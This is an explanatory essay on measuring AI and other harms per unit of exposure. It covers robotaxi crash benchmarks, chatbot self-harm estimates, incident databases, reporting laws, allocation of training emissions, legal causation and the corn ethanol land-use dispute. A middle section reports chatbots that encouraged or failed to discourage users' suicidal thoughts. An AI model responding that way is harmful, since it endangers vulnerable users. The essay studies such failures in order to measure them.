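These comparisons depend on how well the benchmark matches Waymo's driving. The company starts with police crash records and total mileage in the counties where it operates. It keeps only passenger vehicles on the types of road its cars use, which leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates in the two cities are similar, at 0.67 and 0.56, so the reduction is larger in San Francisco (90%) than in Phoenix (71%) because the benchmark is higher there.

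People also fail to report many crashes, while driverless-car companies must report even minor ones. Waymo assumes that drivers don't report 32% of injury crashes, and raises the human injury benchmark to account for this. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the benchmarks for airbags and serious injuries, so if drivers don't report some of those crashes either, the true reductions are larger than the table shows.

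Even a count of crashes depends on the choice of unit. When two drivers collide, the police record one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so the right comparison is the rate of 3.3. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look 1.8 times as dangerous if an analyst compared it with the crash rate instead.

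The average reduction also combines very different results for different types of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than the benchmark, but only 48% fewer front-to-rear injury crashes, in which one vehicle hits the back of another. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of the benchmark's. Their share is higher even though their rate is about half the benchmark's, because other types of crash fell much further. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), which studies the mix of crash types, also distinguishes a crash type's rate from its share of the total.

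Researchers outside Waymo have reached a similar conclusion with older data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Its researchers read the reports of 736 crashes that driverless-car companies sent to the federal government from 2021 to 2024, and kept only the 22% that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the crashes that were kept, in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower overall but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, it was 4% higher than the human rate.

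The better safety features of newer cars seem to explain little of Waymo's advantage. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest cars. A more important limit is that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so these results cannot be extended to driving everywhere.

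Federal rules require self-driving car companies to report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. The IIHS researchers found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise cars and 10 involving Zoox cars, but without mileage for either company, we can't tell from these counts which was safer.

Federal records show 537 driverless-car incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues had to estimate the industry's total mileage, which they put at 57 million miles in 2024 and 187 million in 2025, so incidents per million miles fell from 9.4 to 5.4. Part of that fall may come from a 2025 amendment that ended the requirement to report trivial events, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Counting fewer such events would lower the rate even if the cars drove no better.

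### Deaths are too rare to compare yet

Waymo does not compare deaths separately from serious injuries, and it still has driven too few miles to do so with any confidence. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show that its rate was lower. For injury crashes, where the benchmark rate is 3.77 per million miles, 800,000 miles without one would be enough.

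Even a very safe fleet will probably have some fatal crashes, since other drivers cause some of them. A fleet with half the human rate of fatal crashes would typically need to drive about 1.2 billion miles before the difference was statistically clear. Over that distance, it would have six fatal crashes, compared with twelve expected at the human rate. Waymo points out that the precision of such comparisons depends mainly on the number of events in the smaller group, so data on the trillions of miles Americans drive each year would add little to data on the billions driven in a few large cities.

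### Per kilometre or per journey

Miles are a natural denominator for cars, but they can give a different ranking from journeys. Flying is the standard example. Suppose that planes cause 0.1 deaths per billion kilometres that passengers travel, and cars cause 3. Suppose also that the average flight is 2,000 kilometres long and the average car journey 15. Planes then cause 200 deaths per billion journeys and cars cause 45. Flying is 30 times as safe per kilometre but more than four times as dangerous per journey. (These numbers are invented, but the reversal is realistic.)

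An insurer that sells cover by the trip would need the figure per journey. That figure would mislead a traveller going to a city 300 kilometres away, because the average car journey is far shorter. Driving there would carry a risk of 900 deaths per billion journeys. The average risk per kilometre understates the risk of a short flight, since most of the danger comes during take-off and landing. If all of it came then, every flight would carry the same risk of 200 deaths per billion journeys, and flying to the city would still be more than four times as safe as driving.

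Robotaxis raise the same issue, because they sometimes drive without passengers. If a robotaxi drove one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, counting the empty miles would double its crashes per passenger journey. Waymo's injury crashes would then be 64% below the benchmark instead of 82%, assuming that private drivers make no extra trips. The 64% figure would be more useful to a city planning for a switch from private cars to robotaxis.

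### Estimating the exposure of chatbots

No public record shows how many conversations people have with chatbots, let alone how many are about a particular subject. Mengesha and colleagues try to estimate trends anyway. They start from a question that fits their template of subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. They then estimate the total harm and the exposure in two periods, and sort the evidence for each estimate into four tiers:

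- Tier 1 is direct measurement by an authoritative source, such as official crash reports.
- Tier 2 combines several partial sources.
- Tier 3 relies on experts to give a plausible range.
- Tier 4 means giving no estimate, because the range covers more than a factor of 100 or the experts cannot agree.

The weaker of the two estimates determines the confidence in the result. If both trends are clear enough, the question receives one of four labels.

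| Label | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Protection for the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continuing what already works |

Their main example is the number of conversations in 2024 and in 2025 in which Americans turned to a chatbot about suicide or self-harm and it encouraged their thoughts or failed to discourage them.

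The exposure estimate combined ChatGPT's published user numbers with its American share and its share of chatbot traffic, which gave 34 million weekly American chatbot users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025. Applying OpenAI's finding that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

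The harm estimate is based on OpenAI's tests of its models on difficult conversations about self-harm, with the share of undesired replies set at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. This gives about 2.4 million undesired conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. Estimated harm rose by a factor of 1.7 while exposure rose by a factor of 3, so harm per exposure fell to roughly 55% of its 2024 level. The trend is labelled "Mitigating", even though there were about 1.6 million more undesired conversations in 2025 than in 2024.

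They also ran a simulation to see how easily errors in the inputs could change the label. It gave "Mitigating" a weight of 58.6%, "Unclassifiable" 31.6% and "Escalating" 9.8%.

### How far to trust the label

The estimate is based on the share of users who show signs of suicidal intent in a given week, and it counts each of them as one conversation, although some will have had several. If these users averaged three such conversations a week in both years, the true totals would be three times as high, but the trend would be the same. The method's main strength is that a constant error like this cancels out when one year's total is divided by the other's.

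The fall in harm per exposure is less certain than it looks, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated harm by multiplying exposure by the share of undesired replies. Dividing by exposure again leaves only that share, which was 60% for 2024 and averaged 33% for 2025. The finding that chatbots became safer per conversation therefore depends entirely on one company's tests on conversations that it chose for their difficulty. The simulation treats errors in harm and exposure as unrelated, even though harm was calculated from exposure, so its weights are a poor guide to how likely the label is to be correct.

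The estimate also assumes that other companies' chatbots improved as much as ChatGPT did. OpenAI's share of users was falling during these two years, and services where people talk to invented characters are popular with teenagers. If ChatGPT handled two-thirds of the relevant conversations in 2025, and every other chatbot still gave undesired replies 60% of the time, the total for 2025 would be about 5.1 million instead of 4 million. Harm per exposure would have fallen to 0.7 of its old value instead of 0.55, and the label would still be "Mitigating".

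Weekly totals show a more encouraging trend than yearly ones. Under the same assumptions, chatbots had about 31,000 undesired conversations a week in January 2024. The number climbed well above 100,000 by July 2025 as use grew, then fell to about 29,000 in December 2025 after OpenAI's updates. The yearly comparison shows harm rising by two-thirds, even though the weekly total ended slightly lower than it started. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

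Incident databases would have been a much worse guide. A language model searched the AI Incident Database for cases that fitted the question and found two incidents in 2024, with one person harmed in each, and 12 in 2025, with 10,014 to 110,025 harms in total. Almost all of the increase in harms came from two reports that were not about single events. One was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, so the harm count rose sharply because a company published useful data. The OECD's monitor had 8 matching entries in 2024 and 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

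### Borrowing from epidemiology

Public-health agencies often have to act on incomplete case counts, and they do so partly by deciding which phase an outbreak has reached. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, propose six phases for AI incidents:

1. No evidence that the harm has occurred
2. Rare occurrence
3. Rapid expansion without effective controls
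4. A persistently high rate without effective controls
5. A persistent but lower rate, with controls
6. Rare occurrence, with controls

Their statistical model first corrects for delays in reporting, then for exposure and media attention. They tested it on driverless cars in California, where companies testing such cars must report collisions within ten days and total mileage every year. These reports let them check the AI Incident Database against a nearly complete record.

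From 2019 to early 2025, monthly incidents in the database barely tracked monthly collisions in the official reports. The correlation was 0.12, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The model assigned the same phase to both in 15% of months, compared with the 10% expected by chance. In mid-2023, it detected a shift in the official reports but not in the database, probably linked to the suspension of Cruise's operations. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a model cannot determine the phase from news reports alone, and that experts should do so using the model as one input.

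They also found that incidents per mile fell while the raw count stayed flat, and took this as a sign that the incidents were due to growing use rather than growing danger. However, the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). Waymo's own figures are better evidence for their interpretation.

Abraham and colleagues had no official record for deepfakes, which are fake images or recordings of real people made by AI. They measured exposure by the number of users who had bookmarked eight popular deepfake tools on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. This number tracks interest among programmers rather than how many deepfakes are made, since one person with one tool can make thousands. The adjusted rate jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for 43 months. Under the six-phase rules, this counted as a persistent harm with controls, but Abraham and colleagues overruled that label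 because nobody had shown that any measure was reducing the risk overall. Their reasoning is sensible, but the most important part of the label came from their judgement rather than the rules.

### An insurer's index of incidents and use

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) compares an index of generative AI incidents with an index of generative AI use. The incident index averages four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, OpenAI's content-moderation figures, and Anthropic's figures for banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The use index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the tokens that models process, and business spending on model access.

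From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the index of use grew 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Leaving out any single series still gave a fall of between 69% and 89%.

This test cannot detect a bias that affects several series at once. If journalists and lawyers lost interest in all but the worst cases as AI became routine, the ratio would fall without any improvement in safety. Trout and colleagues suspect that such underreporting is growing. Counts of banned accounts, however, include harms that companies prevented and rise as detection improves, which makes the improvement in safety look smaller than it is.

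Trout and colleagues make only one comparison within a single company, and it shows a much smaller change. OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while messages grew 5.8-fold, so the figure per message fell by only about 12%. Dividing by business spending gives a much larger fall. Spending grew 25-fold over two years, and entries in the AI Incident Database per dollar fell by 91%. Trout and colleagues call the overall result "directional but not definitive" (Trout works for an AI underwriting company). That is fair, and the direction agrees with the evidence from cars and chatbots, but the 80% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much safer AI has become.

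### Three denominators in one hospital

Hospitals keep better records of harm than most AI users, but Santoro's three possible denominators for them all have practical problems. Suppose a hospital records 10 injuries in a year that AI may have contributed to. That year, its AI systems produced 2 million outputs, clinicians made 40,000 decisions in response to AI recommendations, and AI was active in 10,000 patient encounters. The rate is one injury per 200,000 outputs, per 4,000 decisions or per 1,000 encounters.

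Most outputs are produced in the background, and current hospital software cannot trace which of them contributed to an injury. The rate per output is also easy to lower without preventing any injuries. Switching on a monitoring tool that produced another 2 million harmless outputs would halve it. Encounters are the easiest to count from existing records, but counting them gives a trivial use of AI the same weight as one that determined the treatment.

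Decisions are the most informative of the three because they are the moments when AI could have changed a patient's care. Hospitals could count them if electronic records marked every AI recommendation and the clinician's response, but most do not. Even then, as Santoro stresses, the rate would not show that AI caused the injuries. Showing causation would require a comparison with similar patients whose clinicians had no AI. Santoro also wants separate rates by race, gender and insurance status, so that a good average does not hide worse care for one group.

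### Slow harms and failed attacks

A chatbot's shocking reply to an American teenager can be in the news within a day. Mengesha and colleagues contrast such cases with a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No single applicant can see the pattern or afford to sue, and the company may eventually replace the model before anyone describes the problem. Harm that builds up over months of ordinary chatbot conversations is just as hard to record, because there is no single event to report.

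Any denominator based on users also leaves out some of the people harmed. Jiao and colleagues describe a case in Almendralejo, Spain, where students used an app to make fake nude images of girls at their school. The girls had never used it. A rate of harm per user would measure how often the app's users cause harm, but it would be a poor measure of the risk to a girl at the school.

Deliberate attacks leave a different gap in the data, because attackers do not announce their failures. Measuring harm per exposure requires counting attempts as well as successes. Mengesha and colleagues tried to do this for cyberattacks on large financial firms and gave up. In the best available data, from the telecoms company Verizon, 87% of recorded incidents at such firms in one year and 96% in the next were successful breaches. Attackers don't succeed nearly that often, so firms probably deal with most failed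 attacks internally and never report them.

Breaches at large financial firms in these data fell from 117 to 50, while breaches across the financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall is probably due to a change in which organisations supplied data, so even the direction of the trend is unclear.

Victims of fraud often don't report it either. The FBI received about 48,000 complaints of investment fraud in 2024 and 73,000 in 2025. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. An older American estimate suggests that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a consumer organisation. If so, the true number of victims could be about 20 times the number of complaints, and a modest rise in the share who complain could produce the whole increase.

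### What reporting laws collect

Incident-reporting laws could supply the missing cases, but the existing ones are narrow. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems, such as some of those in hiring and healthcare, must report serious incidents to national authorities. Companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models must report them to the EU's AI Office. According to Mengesha and colleagues, neither the national authorities nor the AI Office has to combine or publish the reports, and the definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms that most people would call serious.

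The duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Santoro wrote in April 2026 that the Act's incident-reporting rules would take effect in August 2026. However, the European Commission had proposed in November 2025 allowing a delay of more than a year for the main rules on high-risk systems, so reports about those systems may arrive later.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires only a handful of companies that develop the most advanced models to report catastrophic harms, security breaches and losses of control over a model. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither law requires these reports to be public. The hypothetical chatbot's 2,000 dangerous answers a week would probably fall outside both laws, since each answer harms at most a few people.

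All these duties produce reports of events but no matching count of users, conversations or decisions. The EU also requires companies to monitor their high-risk systems and most capable models after release, which could yield exposure data. But the rules do not specify a method, so two companies could measure exposure in different units, and neither would have to publish the result.

California requires companies testing driverless cars to report both collisions and miles driven, and penalizes those that don't comply. A similar rule for chatbots could require companies to report the number of messages and users in each period alongside any incidents. Companies already have these numbers, and OpenAI regularly announces its weekly users. Counting conversations on a particular subject, such as medicine or suicide, would take more work, but OpenAI has published estimates of this kind.

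## How should a shared harm be divided, and when is it better to ask what a decision changes?

A dairy cow yields milk and eventually meat, and no measurement can show how much of her methane to attribute to each. In life cycle assessment, dividing such a shared burden is called allocation. The same problem arises when one AI model serves thousands of products or several companies contribute to a single injury.

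Suppose a farm produces 8,000 kilograms of milk and 200 kilograms of meat a year for each cow it keeps, and emits 10,000 kilograms of CO2e in the process. Milk has 3 megajoules of food energy per kilogram and sells for $0.40, while meat has 10 megajoules and sells for $4. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Basis of the split | Milk's share of emissions | CO2e per kg of milk | CO2e per kg of meat |
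|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 98% | 1.2 kg | 1.2 kg |
| Food energy | 92% | 1.2 kg | 3.8 kg |
| Price | 80% | 1.0 kg | 10 kg |

Milk's footprint hardly changes, because milk carries most of the burden under every rule, but the meat's footprint varies eightfold. A burger chain that buys old dairy cows therefore has an incentive to argue for dividing the burden by mass.

ISO 14044 gives an order of preference, and avoiding allocation comes first. Analysts can subdivide the process, for example by assigning the milking machines' electricity to the milk alone, or they can expand the system and report one footprint for the milk and meat together. Many analysts then subtract the emissions of whatever the second product replaces. If meat from a specialised beef herd causes 25 kilograms of CO2e per kilogram, the credit for the dairy farm's 200 kilograms of meat is 5,000 kilograms of CO2e, and the milk's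 footprint falls to about 0.6.

If analysts cannot avoid allocation, the standard's second choice is to divide the burdens by physical cause, based on how they change when the farm produces more of one product. An analyst might work out how much extra feed a cow needs for each extra litre of milk. Being a physical quantity is not enough to make weight a valid basis for this split. The last resort is to divide the burdens by some other relationship, such as price.

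The standard gives no reasons for this order, and specialists still disagree about it. Those who prefer prices argue that farmers keep cows for the money, so revenue explains why the emissions happen. But prices change for reasons unrelated to the climate. If the price of milk doubled, the meat's footprint would fall from 10 kilograms to 5.6, even if nothing on the farm changed.

### Spreading a training run over its answers

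A company trains a model once and then uses it billions of times. If training causes 10,000 tonnes of CO2e and the model gives 10 billion answers before the company retires it, each answer's share is 1 gram. If it gives 100 billion, the share is 0.1 grams. The invented chatbot from the first section would reach 10 billion answers in five weeks and 100 billion in just under a year.

Bashir, Grimaldi and colleagues, in *Amortizing AI Training Carbon Footprint* (2026), examine why this simple division gives such different results in practice. They all work for Amazon, which sells computing to many AI companies. They identify three challenges: deciding what counts as training, choosing the unit of use, and forecasting how much use there will be.

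The emissions attributed to training BLOOM, an open language model trained in France, depend on what is counted. The electricity that the AI chips used during the final run accounts for 24.7 tonnes. Adding idle servers and shared infrastructure raises the figure to 39.3 tonnes, and adding hardware manufacturing raises it to 50.5. With experiments, failed runs and evaluation, the total is 123.8 tonnes, five times the narrowest figure. The gap can be much larger for new kinds of model. For a speech model called Moshi, the final run caused only 4% of the project's emissions.

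Dividing by requests assigns the same share of the harm to a one-word classification as to a long conversation. Dividing by tokens is fairer, but it still assigns too little to a hard question with a short answer. Computing time on the chips tracks resource use most closely, but to use it a company must forecast how difficult future requests will be, as well as how many there will be. Bashir and colleagues reject dividing by revenue for public reports, since a model would look cleaner simply because its owner charged more for it.

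The third challenge has no technical solution, because nobody knows during training how popular a model will be or when a better one will replace it. Four older models lasted between 13 and 25 months before their owners replaced or retired them. Bashir and colleagues suggest assigning a provisional amount of emissions to each request, updating it regularly, and making a final correction when the model is retired. Suppose a company expects 100 billion requests and assigns 0.1 grams to each, but retires the model after 40 billion. It has accounted for 4,000 of the 10,000 tonnes. The correction spreads the other 6,000 tonnes over the same 40 billion requests, which raises the amount per request to 0.25 grams. Without it, some emissions would go uncounted whenever a company overestimated how much a model would be used.

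Bashir and colleagues multiply three sources of variation (about 5-fold for the boundary, 6- to 25-fold for the unit and 2-fold for the lifetime) and conclude that two defensible reports on the same model could differ by a factor of more than 100. That is true for an unusually simple or demanding request. The choice of unit only shifts the burden from some requests to others, so it doesn't change the result for the average request. For that request, the gap is closer to tenfold unless the forecasts of daily use also differ.

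They also calculate how much smaller a request's footprint appears if a company leaves out training, for a large model that took about 45,000 megawatt-hours to train.

| What counts as training | Training's share at 10 million requests a day | At 100 million | At 2.5 billion | At 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final run only | 94% | 63% | 6% | 2% |
| Research and development too | 99% | 89% | 25% | 8% |

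The hypothetical chatbot answers about 286 million messages a day. If its model were of this kind, training would account for roughly 37% of the footprint under the narrow count and 75% under the wide one.

Allocation gets harder still when other companies build products on the model. If every company that uses Meta's open model Llama 3 reported the full training emissions, the same tonnes would be counted thousands of times, but if each left them to somebody else, they wouldn't be counted at all. Bashir and colleagues find that none of ISO's options fits. A physical split needs each company's share of total use, which nobody can observe once people have downloaded a model. A split by revenue needs figures that companies keep secret. Expanding the system doesn't work either, because the products built on the model are not substitutes for one another. A simple alternative is for only the trainer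 to report training emissions, which would at least count every tonne once.

A share of the training emissions, however it is calculated, is a poor guide to whether someone should send one more message, because those emissions have already occurred and another answer adds nothing to them. Bashir and colleagues make the same point about hardware. When a company decides where to run a job, the emissions from building its servers have already occurred, and counting them can lead it to a worse choice. The argument weakens over several years, since heavy use of one model encourages a company to train the next.

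### When either cause would have been enough

With emissions, every contributor adds something to the total. Other harms occur in full once there is enough of a cause, and further causes add nothing. Suppose two firms each leak enough poison into a lake to kill all the fish. To find what difference firm A made, we compare the actual lake with one that only firm B had polluted. The fish are dead in both, so A's contribution is zero, and by the same reasoning so is B's. This measure is called the last-in contribution because it treats each firm as if it had acted last.

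The measure fails in the opposite direction when it takes both firms to cause the harm. If each leak is harmless alone but the two chemicals react to form a poison, removing either firm saves all the fish. Each firm's last-in contribution is then 100%, and the shares add up to 200%.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a harm into shares that always add up to the whole. An analyst lists every order in which the parties could have arrived, records how much harm each party adds on arrival, and averages each party's additions across the orders. If two leaks, A and B, are each sufficient to cause the whole harm, the one that comes first adds all of it and the other adds nothing, so each leak's share is half.

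The method also handles unequal roles. Suppose a developer releases an image model, and two apps each use it to spread fake nude pictures of the same person. With the model, one app would have been enough to do the full damage, but neither could have done any without it. There are six possible orders of arrival. The developer completes the harm in the four where it comes second or third, so its share is two-thirds. Each app completes the harm only in the order where the developer comes first and that app comes second, so each app's share is one-sixth.

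The Shapley value has its own weaknesses. It assigns two firms half the harm each, whether either firm's leak alone would have killed the fish or both leaks were needed. A regulator would want to know which, because stopping one firm saves the fish only if both leaks were needed. The shares also depend on who counts as a separate party. If three firms each leak enough to kill the fish, each is assigned a third, but if two of them merge, their joint share drops from two-thirds to half.

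Competition between chatbots can produce the same pattern as the two leaks. Suppose the invented chatbot has a rival with the same size and failure rate, and each chatbot's users would switch to the other if theirs closed. Together the two give 4,000 seriously harmful answers a week. Without them, the same people would get 3,200 from older sources. If one company shuts down, its users switch and the total stays at 4,000, so each company can correctly state that its own chatbot adds no harm. If both shut down, there would be 800 fewer harmful answers, and the Shapley value assigns 400 of these to each company.

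### What courts do

The usual legal test of causation asks whether the injury would have happened but for the defendant's conduct. If the test were taken literally, both polluters would escape liability. Courts have long rejected this result. In a 1920 Minnesota case, a fire for which a railway was responsible merged with another before burning the plaintiff's property. The state's supreme court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage.

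A worker with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, may have breathed in asbestos fibres at several workplaces, and doctors cannot show which exposure caused the disease. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), Britain's House of Lords allowed such workers to claim against any employer that had wrongfully and materially increased the risk. Four years later, in *Barker v Corus*, it limited each employer's payment to its share of the risk. Victims would have lost the shares of any employers that had gone bankrupt. Within months, Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma. A victim can now collect the entire sum from one employer, which can then try to recover part of it from the others.

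In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiff blamed her illness on DES, a drug her mother had taken in pregnancy, but could not identify which of about 200 companies had made the pills. California's supreme court held that each defendant could be liable for a part of the damages equal to its share of the market, unless it proved that it could not have supplied the pills.

Market share was a reasonable measure of the risk each DES maker had created, because they all sold essentially the same drug. Market shares could in principle also divide a harm such as a fraud committed with a cloned voice, when nobody can tell which company's software produced it, but AI products with equal market shares can have very different failure rates and safeguards. A court that divided damages by number of users would make a careful company pay as much as a careless one of the same size, and neither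 could reduce its share by making its product safer.

### Parfit's two shooters

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that we should not judge an act only by the difference it makes by itself. In one of his cases, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot would have killed. Neither shooter makes the victim worse off, given what the other does. If only the effects of single acts counted, neither would have done wrong by killing, which Parfit found absurd. He proposed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it causes none on its own. To exclude bystanders, he counted only the acts of the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently.

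In another of Parfit's cases, a thousand torturers each press a button that imperceptibly increases the pain of each of a thousand victims. Together they cause agony, but someone who judged each press separately would find it harmless, because no victim could tell whether that button had been pressed.

Frank Jackson, another philosopher, replied that a group can act wrongly without each member's act being wrong. On this view, the two shooters together did something terrible, and we rightly condemn each of them for being willing to kill. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), defends counting the difference each act makes by looking at its expected effects. If a shop orders chickens in crates of 25, most purchases change nothing, but about one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that the shop orders about one more. The same reasoning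 applies to a chatbot company that adds servers in batches. Almost no query triggers a purchase, but the rare one that does causes the company to buy a whole batch.

Kagan's argument works well for energy use, where nobody knows who will cross the threshold. It doesn't help with the two shooters if each knows that the other will fire, or with the two chatbot companies if each is sure that its users would switch. In the chatbot case, we must either agree with Parfit that the companies share responsibility for a harm neither could prevent alone, or conclude that neither has a reason to stop. The case for a rule that binds both companies is therefore strongest when neither makes a difference by itself.

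### From shares to changes: the case of corn ethanol

Allocation is part of attributional modelling, which assigns a product or activity its share of existing burdens. Consequential modelling estimates how a decision changes total burdens. The two methods can lead to different conclusions about whether a policy helps, as they did for American policy on corn ethanol.

By 2007, most life cycle studies had found that ethanol made from corn causes somewhat lower emissions than petrol. Growing corn, refining it and burning the fuel release more greenhouse gas than producing and burning petrol, but the corn takes carbon dioxide out of the air as it grows. With this uptake subtracted, ethanol's emissions in a widely used model were 74 grams of CO2e per megajoule of fuel, 20% less than petrol's 92.

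Searchinger, Heimlich and colleagues (2008), in *Use of U.S. Croplands for Biofuels Increases Greenhouse Gases*, objected that the land was already being used to grow food and animal feed. If American farmers turn corn into fuel, people and livestock still need to eat, so grain prices rise and farmers elsewhere plough up forest and grassland. They used a model of world agriculture to estimate the effect of the United States producing an extra 56 billion litres of ethanol a year.

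In the model, the ethanol used the corn from 12.8 million hectares. A by-product of ethanol replaced about a third of the lost animal feed, and higher prices reduced demand a little, but American corn exports still fell by 62%. Farmers around the world brought 10.8 million hectares of new land into cultivation, often with lower yields. Each hectare released an average of 351 tonnes of CO2e, or about 3.8 billion tonnes in total. The ethanol saved 1.8 tonnes a year for each hectare of corn, about 23 million tonnes altogether, so it would take well over 160 years to make up for the land clearance. (The paper's own figure is 167.)

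Spread over 30 years of ethanol production, the clearance added 104 grams per megajoule. That brought ethanol to 177 grams, 93% more than petrol. Choosing 30 years is an allocation decision, much like choosing a model's lifetime. Spread over 100 years, the same clearance would add about 31 grams, and ethanol would emit about 14% more than petrol. Searchinger and colleagues chose 30 years because emissions cuts in that period matter most for avoiding irreversible climate damage.

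A consequential total can also hide a harm of another kind. In their model, farmers didn't replace all the grain partly because people ate less meat and dairy, and about half of this reduction came from poorer diets in developing countries. The reduction lowered the emissions figure, so it counted in ethanol's favour.

### Eighteen years of revised estimates

Later studies mostly found smaller effects, but they haven't converged on a number. *Indirect Land-Use Change*, a review by the American research institute Resources for the Future, traces the revisions of one leading economic model, GTAP. The model's estimate of land-use emissions fell from 27 grams per megajoule in 2010 to 12 in 2017, as researchers added cheaper sources of land, such as old pasture, and allowed for more than one harvest a year.

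If the other emissions are kept as in the 2008 paper, ethanol breaks even with petrol when land-use change adds 18 grams. It is about 10% worse than petrol at 27 grams and about 7% better at 12. So revisions that are small compared with the original 104 grams still determine whether the policy helps the climate. In a comparison that the US Environmental Protection Agency coordinated in 2023, one model's estimate was slightly below zero.

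Much of the disagreement comes from a few assumptions that are hard to check, such as how much yields rise when crop prices do. Searchinger and colleagues assumed no net effect, while later GTAP studies assumed a 0.25% rise in yields for every 1% increase in price. According to Resources for the Future, the evidence is too weak to settle on a precise value.

Attempts to settle the question by reviewing the literature or measuring land directly have led to further disputes. Scully (2021) reported that estimates of ethanol's total emissions ranged from about 105 grams per megajoule in 2009 to about 52. *Comment on ‘Carbon Intensity of corn ethanol in the United States’* replied that the review's best estimate combined parts of different studies in a way that favoured low values. The review's central figure for land-use change was roughly half the smallest comparable estimate it covered.

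In 2022, a team led by Tyler Lark estimated how much carbon American soils had lost because of ethanol. Adding this loss to the government's official analysis changed ethanol's estimated emissions from 21% lower than petrol's to at least 24% higher. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) objected that the implied losses per acre were probably ten times too high. In *Reply to Taheripour et al*, a response to other critics, Lark's team pointed out that it had identified the converted land from USDA's own survey, which classed it as pasture or conservation land.

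Kline and Efroymson (2021), from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, go further and argue that nobody can verify or validate estimates of indirect land-use change. Resources for the Future also considers the estimates difficult to check but reports broad agreement that the effect exists. California includes an estimate in each fuel's score. The European Union judged the estimates too uncertain for that and limits fuels made from food crops instead. In 2025, the US Congress told the Treasury to leave indirect land-use change out of a tax credit for clean fuels, which means the credit counts the effect as zero.

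### The dispute of 2014

In the *Journal of Industrial Ecology* in 2014, Richard Plevin, Mark Delucchi and Felix Creutzig drew a general lesson from cases like ethanol. They argued that attributional studies, which add up emissions along a product's supply chain, mislead policymakers who use them to estimate the benefits of a climate policy. Policymakers need to know the total change that a policy causes, and these studies aren't designed to measure it.

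Several groups replied. Dale and Kim (2014), in *Can the Predictions of Consequential Life Cycle Assessment Be Tested*, doubted that economic models can accurately predict how whole markets will respond. Brandão, Clift and colleagues (2014), in *The Use of Life Cycle Assessment*, defended attributional studies for purposes such as product labels and checking compliance with regulations. In another journal, Sangwon Suh and Yi Yang raised an objection similar to Dale and Kim's and accused advocates of consequential studies of crediting their method with uncanny abilities.

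Plevin, Delucchi and Creutzig (2014), in *Response to "On the uncanny capabilities of consequential LCA"*, denied claiming this and quoted their own warnings that economic modelling brings large uncertainties. They saw this uncertainty as useful information, because a government should prefer a policy that is beneficial under every plausible scenario to one that might backfire. An attributional figure with a narrow error range can hide that nobody knows whether the policy will help.

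The critics are right that the predictions are hard to test, but that isn't a reason to leave out the market effects, because leaving them out assumes they are zero. Applying Plevin's rule to ethanol gives a clear answer without a precise estimate. Fuel from corn helps in some plausible models and harms in others, while fuel from waste that would otherwise rot avoids the land problem almost entirely. The rule is less useful when every option could backfire.

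Brandão and colleagues have the stronger case on labels and compliance. A producer can document its own fertiliser and electricity use, but not what a farmer in Brazil did in response to a price change. Plevin and colleagues never rejected using attributional studies for labels and compliance, and they accepted that such studies can help assign responsibility. The two sides therefore disagreed less here than their titles suggest.

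### Using both, in order

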